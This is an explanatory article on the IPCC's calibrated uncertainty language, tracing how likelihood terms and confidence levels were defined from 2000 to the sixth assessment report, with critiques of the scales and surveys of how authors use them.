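# The IPCC's calibrated uncertainty language: likelihood terms and confidence levels

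## How the IPCC came to fix the meaning of its uncertainty terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change, its effects and the possible responses to it. Since 2001, many of its authors have labelled their main findings with calibrated language, which consists of terms that a published scale defines so that all authors can use them the same way. Likelihood terms express the probability of an event or outcome. In a recent IPCC summary, for example, "very likely" means a probability of 90% or more. Confidence levels, from very low to very high, rate how well founded a finding is.

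The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Three groups of authors, called Working Groups, divide up the published literature. Working Group I now covers the physical science, Working Group II impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III mitigation, or ways to limit climate change. They have produced assessment reports in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2013–14 and 2021–23, and authors are now writing the seventh. According to *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, a council of national science academies, more than a thousand volunteer scientists draft and review a report, while governments agree on its scope, nominate authors and approve the summaries line by line. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for the 2001 Working Group I volume lists 122 lead authors, 515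 contributing authors and 337 expert reviewers, and delegations from 99 countries attended the approval session in Shanghai.

### Before there was a scale

In the IPCC's first two reports, each team chose its own way to describe uncertainty. In 1990 Working Group I gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, but did not state the probability that the true value lay within it, as the IPCC (2007) acknowledged in a history of its practice. In 1995 Working Group I used 90% confidence intervals for its carbon budgets, but based its ranges for the warming or cooling influence of gases and aerosols largely on the spread of published values. Working Group II meanwhile attached low, medium or high confidence to its findings, and Working Group III mostly reported ranges from the literature, as Swart, Bernstein and colleagues recount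 in *Agreeing to disagree* (2008).

Richard Moss, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, took up the problem for the third report. Their chapter in *Guidance Papers on the Cross Cutting Issues of the Third Assessment Report*, Moss and Schneider (2000), is the system's founding text. They found that earlier authors had used "almost certain", "probable", "likely", "possible", "improbable" and "doubtful" without agreeing on what the words meant, so usage varied from chapter to chapter and report to report.

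Ranges, like words, could mislead readers. In 1995 Working Group III put the damage from climate change at $5 to $125 per ton of carbon emitted. This range covered only the authors' various best guesses, and nobody had estimated how high or low the damage could go, but a reader might take $125 for the worst case.

Moss and Schneider also responded to scientists who would rather not give probabilities at all, arguing that readers would then supply their own. Economists who model climate policy often need a probability for each outcome, and if climate scientists don't provide one, the economists will have to make one up with less knowledge of the subject.

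### Two senses of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" has two meanings in this literature, and Moss and Schneider used both. When they complained that IPCC authors had not calibrated their terms, they meant that nobody had attached numbers to the words. Elsewhere in the paper, they credited weather forecasters, bookmakers and tournament bridge players with "well-calibrated forecasts", meaning that events happened about as often as these people predicted. For example, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain.

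The IPCC system gives its likelihood terms agreed numerical meanings, but it cannot ensure that authors judge those likelihoods accurately. Authors could follow the scale exactly and still be badly overconfident, for example if only half of the findings they called "likely" turned out to be true. This is hard to check. A weather forecaster learns the result the next day, whereas many IPCC findings concern the end of the century or a single question about the past, such as what caused the warming since 1950.

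Moss and Schneider knew the psychological evidence that people are right less often than their stated confidence implies. They also reported the objection by Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists that this overconfidence is a product of artificial laboratory tasks. As a precaution, authors following their procedure were still to set the extremes of a range before the best estimate, because people who start from a central value tend to stay too close to it.

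### The guidance of 2000

In Moss and Schneider's scheme, a probability is the degree of belief among authors and reviewers that something will happen, given the observations, model results and theory they have. This is the Bayesian view, in which people start from a prior belief and revise it as evidence comes in. Some scientists objected that a probability should come from a long series of observations or repeated trials. Moss and Schneider replied that an unlimited set of identical trials is a convenient fiction even in the laboratory, and that policymakers need expert judgment at a particular time, whether or not it is subjective. But they asked authors to state whether each probability rests on statistics or on judgment.

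They recommended seven steps, which they meant for the few major conclusions of each chapter:

1. Identify the factors and uncertainties most likely to affect the finding, and specify which factors the team is holding fixed.
2. Document the ranges and distributions in the literature and the kinds of evidence behind them.
3. Decide how precise the finding can be. Sometimes "increase" or "decrease" is all that the evidence will bear.
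4. Describe the distribution of possible values: first the end points and any improbable outcomes with grave consequences, then the shape, then the central value if there is a sensible one.
5. Rate the state of knowledge in the standard terms.
6. Write a traceable account, a passage that explains how the team arrived at its estimate.
7. Optionally, use formal methods for drawing out expert judgment, with help from outside specialists.

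The fourth step included a warning against averaging expert estimates that disagree sharply. In a survey of 16 climate scientists, one gave an estimate of climate sensitivity radically different from those of the other 15. Authors who found such a split were supposed to present both views and how much support each had, because a merged distribution would hide the disagreement.

The traceable account was to cover the lines of evidence, the standards the team applied to them and how it combined them. If authors widened a range because the models left out a process known to operate, the account should record the adjustment so that others could judge it or do it differently. Moss and Schneider also suggested rating each link in a chain of reasoning, because low confidence in a conclusion may come from one speculative link among several solid ones.

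Moss and Schneider proposed rating confidence on five levels, with cut-offs at probabilities of 0.05, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.95. "High confidence" meant a probability between 0.67 and 0.95. They added four terms to explain why confidence was high or low. A finding was "well established" if there was much evidence and much agreement, and "speculative" if there was little of either. "Established but incomplete" meant that experts agreed but had little evidence, and "competing explanations" meant that there was much evidence but experts interpreted it differently. They kept these terms as a supplement to the scale because the terms do not correspond neatly to probabilities.

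Moss and Schneider's sharpest advice was about using the middle of the confidence scale for vague claims. Someone who knows almost nothing about El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, could give "medium confidence" to the claim that global warming could increase its frequency, and the same rating to the claim that warming could decrease it. Both ratings would be correct, but a reader would learn nothing useful from them. Moss and Schneider preferred claims specific enough to be proved wrong, such as that warming of more than two degrees would cause a substantial increase in El Niño frequency. They had low confidence in that claim, but readers would learn more from the rating.

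### The likelihood scale of 2001

Author teams used the vocabulary from this guidance but skipped most of the procedure. Swart and colleagues attribute this partly to lack of time, because IPCC authors are volunteers with other jobs, and applying a table of terms is much quicker than following seven steps. Working Group II largely adopted the confidence scale. Working Group III, with few exceptions, ignored the guidance.

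Working Group I made its own scale and defined the terms in a footnote to its summary, which the website GreenFacts reproduces in full. "Likely" meant a 66–90% chance that a result is true, "very likely" 90–99% and "virtually certain" more than 99%. The ranges did not overlap, so calling a finding "likely" also meant that it was not "very likely". The journalist Richard Kerr read the term this way in *Rising Global Temperature, Rising Uncertainty* (2001), where he quoted the report's central finding, that most of the warming of the past 50 years was likely due to greenhouse gases, and explained "likely" as a 66% to 90% chance.

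It was less clear how the authors reached such a term. Swart and colleagues, drawing on a study of how Working Group I produced its report, describe a case in which observations and models indicated a human influence on climate with more than 90% probability. The lead authors had doubts about the models, so they lowered the term from "very likely" to "likely". That may well have been sensible, but they did not make their reasoning explicit, as a traceable account is meant to do.

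The two numerical scales also appeared together in one Working Group II table, which GreenFacts reproduces with its notes. There, "likely" means 66–90% and "high confidence" means 67–95%, so a reader could reasonably wonder how the two terms differed.

### The note of 2005

In May 2004 the IPCC brought 79 experts to Maynooth, Ireland, to resolve this. *Describing Scientific Uncertainties in Climate Change to Support Analysis of Risk* (Manning, Petit and colleagues, 2004), the report of the meeting, traces the working groups' different uses of the terms to the habits of different expert communities. Working Group I had clearly meant the probability of outcomes, even though its footnote used the phrase "judgmental estimates of confidence". Working Group II had meant the degree of understanding and consensus, but sometimes used confidence in place of probability. The participants wanted each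 word to have one meaning throughout the next report, and wanted authors to keep likelihood separate from confidence in the underlying science. They also recognised that Working Group III would find either scale difficult to use, because economists and social scientists do not usually express uncertainty in such terms.

The result was IPCC (2005), four pages of guidance for the fourth report's authors, which set out three scales. One describes the amount of evidence and the level of agreement in words alone. Another gives confidence as odds of being correct, so that "high confidence" means "about 8 out of 10". The third gives the likelihood of well-defined outcomes, and it removed the upper limit on "likely", which now meant any probability above 66%. A finding with a 97% probability was therefore both "likely" and "very likely", and readers could no longer infer from "likely" that the authors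 had ruled out "very likely".

Authors were to choose among the scales according to how much they knew. If the direction of change was unclear, they should only describe the factors involved. If they knew a trend or an order of magnitude, they could use evidence and agreement, or confidence. They could use likelihood terms for events whose probability they could estimate, and should present a full probability distribution where one existed. In its guidance notes, the IPCC also reserved low and very low confidence for areas of major concern, and warned authors not to use the middle of the likelihood scale to express a lack of knowledge.

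The table compares these scales with those in the 2010 guidance note, which applied to the fifth report. In the 2000–2001 column, the confidence levels and qualitative terms come from Moss and Schneider, and the likelihood terms come from Working Group I.

| Term | 2000–2001 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high confidence | 95–100% | at least 9 out of 10 | no number |
| High confidence | 67–95% | about 8 out of 10 | no number |
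| Medium confidence | 33–67% | about 5 out of 10 | no number |
| Low confidence | 5–33% | about 2 out of 10 | no number |
| Very low confidence | 0–5% | less than 1 out of 10 | no number |
| Virtually certain | more than 99% | more than 99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | more than 90% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | more than 66% | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not (in 2001 "medium likelihood") | 33–66% | 33–66% | 33–66% |
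| Unlikely | 10–33% | less than 33% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | less than 10% | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | less than 1% | less than 1% | 0–1% |
| Evidence and agreement | four terms, from "speculative" to "well established" | evidence from limited to much; agreement from low to high | evidence limited, medium or robust; agreement low, medium or high |

### Three Working Groups, three scales

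The Working Groups still expressed uncertainty differently after the 2005 notes. In the 2007 report, Working Group I relied mainly on likelihood, Working Group II mainly on confidence, and Working Group III only on evidence and agreement. Working Group I also added "extremely likely" (above 95%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (below 5%). The InterAcademy Council later pointed out that these additions created awkward overlaps. For example, an event with a probability of 55% was both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not".

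Swart and colleagues defended such differences between the working groups as legitimate. They wrote before the 2007 report was final and argued mostly from the 2001 report, and three of the four were Working Group III authors. They pointed out that Working Group I has long, worldwide series of measurements, while Working Group II has shorter and patchier records and needs many assumptions to connect a change in an ecosystem with a change in climate. Working Group III deals with what people will choose to do, and probabilities are poorly suited to that. The cost of cutting emissions depends on which policies governments adopt, so an author who gave a probability for that cost would be forecasting the decisions of the people the report is meant to inform.

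That is a good argument for sparing Working Group III the numerical scales. It is a weaker argument for the difference between Working Groups I and II, since by Swart and colleagues' own account both were expressing subjective judgments and differed in how precise their information was. Swart and colleagues also conceded that policymakers might take a "likelihood" for something more objective than a "confidence level" and give it too much weight. To address this, they proposed explaining more fully where each key finding came from. Moss and Schneider had already asked for this in the form of the traceable account, but Swart and colleagues noted that neither the 2001 nor the 2007 report had put it into practice.

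### The review of 2010

Early in 2010, critics found errors in the IPCC's 2007 report, including a badly wrong figure for the melting of Himalayan glaciers. The UN Secretary-General and the chair of the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council to review how the panel worked, and the council appointed a committee of twelve, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro.

The committee thought the 2005 notes on uncertainty were a good starting point, but that authors had not followed them consistently. It was most critical of Working Group II, which had stated with "high confidence" that in some African countries climate change could cut yields from rain-fed farming "by up to 50% by 2020". The claim rested on only a few unpublished studies. Readers would have seen this if the report had rated the evidence and agreement behind the claim, instead of using a confidence level that meant "about 8 out of 10".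 The claim was also almost impossible to refute, because a fall of 2% is also a fall of "up to 50%". The committee saw little value in high confidence that authors could reach by being vague. Moss and Schneider had given much the same warning ten years earlier, using El Niño as their example.

The committee also doubted that anyone needed separate numerical scales for likelihood and confidence. IPCC authors had illustrated the distinction in 2007 with dice: one can have high confidence that two sixes in a row are extremely unlikely. The committee asked why one wouldn't just say that two sixes are extremely unlikely. The example makes the objection look stronger than it is, because everybody knows how fair dice behave, whereas a climate model can give an outcome a high probability and still deserve little trust. But the 2005 notes had expressed both likelihood and confidence as chances, which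 made them hard to tell apart in practice.

The InterAcademy Council recommended that all three Working Groups rate evidence and agreement in their summaries, and add a probability only where appropriate. It also said that authors should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and should state whether each probability came from measurements, model runs or expert judgment. The IPCC welcomed the review when it met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2010, according to the preamble to its *Decisions taken by the Panel at its 32nd Session* (2010). The new guidance note for the fifth report kept confidence and likelihood as separate scales, but no longer defined confidence levels with numbers.

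## How a finding is given a confidence level or a likelihood

Teams writing an IPCC chapter work from the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, who included a co-chair of each Working Group, wrote it after a two-day meeting in California. The IPCC kept the same rules for its sixth report, according to *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Harris, 2021), a philosophy thesis on the system.

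The rules apply to key findings, which are the conclusions a team may include in its chapter's summary. For each finding, the team rates the evidence and the agreement, decides whether it can combine the two ratings into a confidence level, and gives a probability only if the evidence allows it.

### Before the team rates anything

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask teams to agree on a balanced way of handling differences before a dispute comes up. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to the numbers in earlier reports. As a safeguard, they suggest that each member write down an estimate of the uncertainty before the group talks. If one author writes a range of 1 to 3 and another writes 0 to 6, the team can see the difference before either persuades the other. Members may still change their minds, but the team should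 leave time to review why.

Experts also tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, the possibility that a model or theory leaves out something important or has the wrong form. Authors should therefore look for sources of uncertainty that published ranges do not cover. They should also consider how their wording affects readers. A 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so a team might report both.

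When evidence and understanding are overwhelming, authors may state a finding as fact, without a confidence level or likelihood term. In 2013, for example, they called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

### The evidence and agreement grid

A team rates evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence can include theory, observations, model results and expert judgment. It is usually most robust when several independent lines of good-quality evidence are consistent. The team also rates agreement as low, medium or high. What it may report depends on which of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement it has.

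| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings | confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | no rule | no rule | confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Low agreement | the two ratings only | no rule | confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |

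Harris points out the gap in the middle of the grid. Members of the writing team later advised authors to give a confidence level there too whenever they could.

Confidence generally rises with both evidence and agreement, but no formula sets the level. Two teams that rate evidence and agreement the same way could reasonably choose different confidence levels. This makes the traceable account important, and Mastrandrea and colleagues require one for every key finding, whichever label it receives.

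### What "low confidence" means now

In the IPCC's 2005 notes, "low confidence" in a finding meant about a 2 in 10 chance that it was correct, so the finding was probably wrong. Since 2010 the term has meant that the grounds for the finding are weak, and it no longer gives a probability that the finding is correct.

Suppose a team has low confidence that rainfall in some region will increase. On the 2005 scale, this meant the claim had about a 2 in 10 chance of being correct, so the chance of no increase was about 8 in 10. Today it means only that the studies are too few, too poor or too inconsistent to support the claim. A team can therefore also have low confidence that rainfall won't increase. On the 2005 scale, those two findings would have contradicted each other, because their probabilities must add up to 100%.

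The Working Group co-chairs explained the change in an IPCC annex, *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, which covers the guidance for the fourth and fifth reports. They wanted to stop people from reading confidence levels as subjective probabilities, because the InterAcademy Council had objected to attaching such probabilities to vague outcomes. But the old numbers could, in principle, be tested by checking whether about 8 in 10 "high confidence" findings held up. Without the numbers, counting how many findings held up can't show that a team uses "high confidence" too freely.

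Mastrandrea and colleagues also asked authors to explain carefully why they present any finding in which they have low or very low confidence.

### Six levels of precision

How precisely a team can state a finding depends on what it knows. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six cases:

- **A.** The quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or impossible to measure. The team gives no confidence level, only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If the change could go either way, it describes what would lead to each.
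- **B.** The team knows the direction of a change but not its size. It gives a confidence level if possible.
- **C.** The team knows the order of magnitude. It gives a confidence level if possible, and rates any assumption on which the estimate depends heavily.
- **D.** The team can give a range. It adds a likelihood for that range if possible, and otherwise only a confidence level.
- **E.** The team can estimate the probability of an event or outcome. It gives a likelihood, and its confidence should be high or very high.
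- **F.** The team has a full probability distribution. It shows the distribution or its percentiles, including the tails where possible, and again its confidence should be high or very high.

In cases E and F, authors need not state their confidence. A likelihood that appears alone therefore carries an unspoken "high confidence" or better.

The list builds on a proposal by Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005) in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*. They tried their version on a chart from the 2001 report that showed how strongly various influences had warmed or cooled the planet since 1750. Greenhouse gases were understood well enough for a full probability distribution. For sulphate particles, authors might defend upper and lower bounds, or perhaps only the claim that the particles cool the planet. Estimates for mineral dust ran from cooling to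 warming, so even the direction was in doubt. The chart still gave dust a range that looked much like the others, though its authors had warned that the ranges had no statistical basis.

### The likelihood scale

The ranges on the likelihood scale have been nested since 2005, so an outcome with a 99% probability is "likely", "very likely" and "virtually certain". Calling an outcome "likely" implies that all the alternatives together are "unlikely", with a probability of 0–33%. The boundaries between terms are fuzzy, so the difference between 65% and 67% matters little. Where authors know enough to write "90–95%", Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that to a likelihood term.

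The IPCC also asks authors to choose the most informative wording. A team that thinks a finding has a 99% probability should therefore write "virtually certain", so a reader who sees "likely" may reasonably suspect that the team could not justify a stronger term. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, finds it unclear whether "likely" with high confidence should mean "likely but not virtually certain".

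As in the 2005 notes, "about as likely as not" must not be used to express a lack of knowledge. *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability and Decision* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) gives an example with coins that helps explain why. If a coin has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, the evidence supports a probability of one half for heads on the next toss. If nobody knows anything about the coin, it might have two heads, and the evidence supports no particular number. "About as likely as not" suits the first case, but in the second an IPCC team should report how little evidence it has.

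### What a range leaves open

In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C and a wider "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C.

The "likely" range has a probability of at least 66%, so there may be up to a 34% chance that the true value lies outside it. The term does not specify how that chance is divided between the two sides, so the probability of more than 4°C could be anywhere from almost zero to 34%. Similarly, the "very likely" range allows a probability of up to 10% for values above 5°C. Many readers would split the remainder evenly, which gives 17% above 4°C and 5% above 5°C. Such ranges are often constructed this way, but the definitions of the terms do not require an even split or limit how far above 5°C the true value might be.

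The worst damage may come from the improbable end of a range, so Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the tails separately. The 2013 report did this for climate sensitivity. It gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and added that a value below 1°C was extremely unlikely and a value above 6°C very unlikely. The 2021 report put the chance of exceeding 5°C at no more than 10%, the same limit the 2013 report had given for 6°C. Both reports expressed medium confidence in the upper limit and high confidence in the lower one.

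### Findings that depend on other findings

A sequence of events can be less likely than not even when each step is "likely". Suppose that A is "likely", and that B is "likely" if A happens. At the bottom of both ranges, the probability that both happen is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 0.44. With a third "likely" step, the probability could be as low as 0.29.

The probability can be lower still when authors assess two outcomes separately. Bradley and colleagues imagine one team reporting that low rainfall is likely and another that low temperatures are likely. If the two outcomes tend not to occur together, the probability of both could be as low as 0.66 + 0.66 − 1, or 0.32.

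Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors to rate a cause and its effect separately. This also keeps the well-understood effects of an improbable disaster from looking poorly understood, as they would if the whole sequence had a single rating. For example, scientists may be very sure that the collapse of a large ice sheet would flood coastal cities, but unsure whether the sheet will collapse this century.

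### Whether agreement can count apart from evidence

Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, doubts that the grid's two dimensions, evidence and agreement, are separate. If scientists base their views on the evidence, it would be odd for them to disagree about a finding with robust evidence. Harris is equally suspicious of high agreement on limited evidence, because something other than the evidence must be persuading the experts, and that looks like a reason for less confidence.

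Members of the writing team explained in 2011 that agreement means consensus across the scientific community, not just within the author team. They distinguished it from consistency because studies can be consistent but all poor. But they added that the amount and quality of the evidence help determine whether consistent evidence brings agreement. As Harris observes, this makes agreement depend on evidence again. She also draws on the philosophers William Rehg and Kent Staley, who found that IPCC authors do not poll scientists and mostly infer agreement from the conclusions of published papers, which are already part of the evidence.

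Low agreement on robust evidence is possible only in the limited sense of Moss and Schneider's "competing explanations", where experts interpret good measurements differently.

High agreement on limited evidence is harder to defend. Mastrandrea and colleagues count theory as evidence, so the evidence for an effect that follows from basic physics isn't limited, even if few people have measured the effect. Bradley and colleagues defend agreement with another coin example, in which an estimate of one half deserves more trust if every expert gives one half than if half of them say zero and the rest say one. That is sensible for someone who cannot examine the experts' reasons, but IPCC authors are supposed to examine them. A team might also count the same thing twice. If ten papers use one dataset and reach one conclusion, the team might raise its ratings for both evidence and agreement. Harris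 would have authors use expert judgment openly when they rate the evidence, without a separate scale for agreement.

### What confidence adds to a probability

Kandlikar and colleagues had objected to pairing the two scales before the 2010 note. A forecaster who gives a 99% chance of rain implies she is nearly sure of it. If she then says she has low confidence in the forecast, her listeners won't know what to think. Kandlikar and colleagues expected authors to avoid such combinations by leaving out low-confidence findings, so that the deepest uncertainties would get too little attention.

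Requiring high confidence before assigning a likelihood removes the forecaster's contradiction, although authors have made exceptions, such as the medium-confidence limit of 6°C in 2013. Harris argues that the requirement creates a different problem, however the terms are interpreted. If a likelihood describes a fact about the world, like the bias of a coin, someone with medium confidence that a coin strongly favours heads should be able to say so. If she may only report medium confidence that the coin will land heads, she has to make a different claim.

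If a likelihood is the authors' degree of belief, and confidence describes how well that belief would hold up to new evidence, then a confidence level alone leaves out the belief. In 2013, for example, IPCC authors had low confidence that thawing permafrost would release 50 to 250 billion tonnes of carbon this century under high emissions. They did not say whether they thought the true figure was likely or virtually certain to fall in that range. This objection to using confidence alone is strongest for ranges like this one. For a simple claim, such as that northern snow cover has shrunk since the mid-20th century, a confidence level can be enough without a probability.

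Dethier examines how authors calculate likelihoods. Some likelihoods come from classical statistics, where a 90% interval comes from a method that captures the true value 90% of the time. Others come from Bayesian statistics, where a 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the evidence and the prior assumptions. IPCC authors sometimes combine the two. For the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019, Ribes and colleagues gave a Bayesian interval of 0.89 to 1.17°C, and Gillett and colleagues gave a classical one of 0.92 to 1.30°C. The IPCC's authors took the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered both intervals and that of a third study, and called this range, 0.8 to 1.3°C, "likely".

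Dethier concludes that a likelihood is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a hypothesis fits the evidence, according to the best method available, rather than a frequency or anyone's degree of belief. On this reading, confidence expresses how far the authors trust that method. But a reader cannot safely use such a score to calculate expected costs, which is what many people want a probability for.

The merged studies had reported 90% intervals, which would normally count as "very likely". Authors often lower the likelihood term in this way to allow for uncertainties that the studies left out. Dethier suggests that authors should lower the likelihood if they are fairly sure the missing uncertainty would weaken the result, and lower their confidence instead if they don't know how it would affect the result. Harris objects that lowering the likelihood can raise the confidence, which makes no sense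 if teams are supposed to settle confidence first.

Bradley and colleagues propose a fix based on this trade-off. In their model, confidence applies to a statement about probability, and it is higher when the statement is less precise. A forecaster's best estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow might be 40–60%, but she could be more confident that it is between 30% and 70%, and more confident still that it is between 10% and 90%. Similarly, a team could report with medium confidence that the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C is below 10%, and with high confidence that it is below 20%. The two statements are compatible, and readers could choose between them according to what is at stake. Someone deciding whether to ride a bus without a ticket can act on a narrow estimate held with little confidence, while someone deciding whether to build a nuclear plant near a town should use a wider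 one held with more confidence.

Bradley and colleagues found no case of IPCC authors reporting the same outcome at two confidence levels. They recommend doing so where it would be informative, because authors who pick one level are partly deciding how cautious their readers should be. They acknowledge that different teams would need to mean the same thing by "high confidence", which would take a common standard like the standard metre in Paris. The IPCC has had no such standard since 2010, when it stopped defining confidence levels with numbers.

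## How authors have used the terms in the reports

In every assessment, IPCC authors have returned to the question of whether people are warming the climate. In 1990 they did not expect an unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect for a decade or more. Working Group I has since put its main conclusion in these terms:

| Year | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate | none |
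| 2001 | Most of the warming of the last 50 years was due to the increase in greenhouse gases | likely (66–90%) |
| 2007 | Most of the warming since the mid-20th century was due to the increase in greenhouse gases | very likely (above 90%) |
| 2013 | Human influence was the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-20th century | extremely likely (95–100%) |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | "unequivocal", with no calibrated term |

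The IPCC's claim about human influence on warming changed between reports, so the terms alone don't show how much surer scientists became. In 1995 the authors said only that they could detect a human influence, without estimating its share of the warming. The claims of 2001 and 2007 are close enough to compare, but part of the step from "likely" to "very likely" may come from how the authors chose the term, because in 2001 they had lowered it to allow for doubts about the models. In 2013 they widened the cause from greenhouse gases to human influence as a whole, which includes the cooling effect of airborne particles.

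In 2021 the authors used "unequivocal" for a weaker claim, that people have caused some warming. They gave the amount of human-caused warming separately, as a "likely" range of 0.8 to 1.3°C by 2010–2019. The bottom of that range is about three quarters of the observed warming, which was about 1.06°C.

The labels also don't show the size of the effect. In 2013, "dominant cause" meant the cause of more than half of the warming, and "extremely likely" applied to that threshold. The same summary gave a best estimate that people had caused about as much warming as had occurred. A reader who remembered only the headline could think that scientists were 95% sure people had caused half of the warming and had no view on the rest. Authors can justify a stronger label by finding more evidence or by making a weaker claim, and a reader has to compare the full sentences to see which they did.

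### More labels, mostly for confidence

Mach, Mastrandrea and colleagues (2017), in *Unleashing expert judgement in assessment*, counted the calibrated terms in the Summaries for Policymakers and the summaries at the head of each chapter in the 2007 and 2013–14 reports. The later reports contained more of these terms, all three Working Groups had shifted towards confidence levels, and fewer findings with low ratings reached the Summaries for Policymakers.

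Janzwood (2020) extended the count to three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming (2018), land (2019), and the oceans and ice (2019), as O'Reilly (2022) recounts in the chapter *Uncertainty*. Authors used an average of 4.3 calibrated terms per page in the 2007 Summaries for Policymakers and about 11 per page in the two 2019 summaries. Confidence levels made up 79% of the terms in the 1.5°C summary, 94% in the land summary and more than 98% in the ocean summary.

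Ratings of evidence and agreement had almost disappeared from these summaries, although the InterAcademy Council had recommended in 2010 that summaries use them. The 1.5°C summary had none, and in the other two they made up 1.5% and 0.5% of the terms. Authors still used these ratings in the chapters, but converted many of them to confidence levels when they wrote the summaries.

Janzwood also counted the terms in the body of the chapters and found that low ratings were fairly common there but nearly absent from the summaries. Authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. A reader of the summary therefore sees mostly the firmer findings, and can't infer from the many "high confidence" ratings how well scientists understand the subject as a whole.

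In the 1.5°C report, 71% of the likelihood terms appeared in a single chapter, which 42% of the report's Working Group I (physical science) authors worked on. This concentration could reflect the habits of physical scientists, but it could also reflect the type of evidence, because model results are easier to express as probabilities than studies of how communities adapt.

### How authors interpret the scales

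Janzwood interviewed 14 people who had worked on the land and ocean reports, most of them chapter authors. Only two had experience of Working Group I, so the interviews provide little evidence about the group that uses likelihood terms most.

Most of the authors interviewed used the evidence and agreement grid to convert the two ratings directly into a confidence level, so that medium evidence and medium agreement gave medium confidence. The 2010 guidance note contains no such formula. Two interviewees thought that the evidence and agreement ratings described the literature, while a confidence level meant that they personally vouched for the finding.

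Authors also differed over likelihood. Most saw it as the result of a particular model or statistical study, which they then had to judge by giving a confidence level. One author treated "very confident" and "very likely" as expressing similar levels of trust. A team projecting glacier loss could have calculated likelihoods from its numbers, but gave "medium confidence" instead because the models were relatively simple. An author on the team admitted that it had not done this consistently.

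Some teams wrote their sections first and added the terms only once they knew which findings would go into the chapter summary. The authors mostly blamed a lack of time. Adding terms afterwards makes it easy to pick one that suits the sentence, but teams are supposed to weigh the evidence before they write the sentence. In the land report, authors also wrote that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary", apparently using "likely" in its everyday sense and not to mean a probability of at least 66%.

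Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, put similar questions to a larger group in a 2018 online survey of IPCC authors working on the sixth report and its special reports. The survey drew 346 people, though many skipped questions. Only 16 physical scientists said how often they followed the guidance note on confidence. Thirteen of them (81%) said always or very frequently, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers.

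The survey also tested how authors interpreted the terms. Kause and colleagues showed authors a likelihood term paired with a confidence level and asked what range of probabilities it expressed. They counted an answer as correct if it lay inside the range in the guidance note.

| Pair of terms | Range in the guidance note | Answers inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
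| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The test was strict, since an answer of "60–80%" for "likely" counted as wrong. But the respondents write the reports, and at least half of their answers for every pair fell outside the official range. When the confidence level dropped from high to medium, their ranges moved towards 50%. They treated lower confidence as a reason to discount the likelihood, although the guidance note gives "likely" the same range at every confidence level.

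Some social scientists objected to using calibrated terms at all. One asked Kause and colleagues, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" O'Reilly worries that the terms affect what the IPCC reports. A key finding is supposed to carry a calibrated term, so research that interprets how people live and make decisions tends not to produce key findings, however useful it may be for adapting to climate change.

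### Two labels on one finding

In the sixth report, authors often gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same finding. In 2021, for example, Working Group I projected with medium confidence that under very high emissions the sea would "likely" rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, compared with 1995–2014. The 2010 guidance note requires more than medium confidence for authors to assign a likelihood.

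The range has medium confidence because the authors included only processes they understood at least moderately well, and left out some ways the Antarctic ice sheet might break up quickly. "Likely" therefore describes the chance of a rise in this range if the omitted processes have little effect. A planner who reads it as the overall chance could underestimate the danger.

The report addresses the omitted processes separately, stating that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes". It gives this figure low confidence, which does not mean that such a rise is improbable.

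The IPCC uses the term "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" for outcomes whose probability is either low or poorly known, so the name can mislead. But a number without a probability is more useful than no number, because engineers who design sea walls need to know about the high end of the range for sea level rise as well as the middle. O'Reilly points out that in 2007, authors left the rapid flow of ice sheets out of their assessment and only noted the omission.

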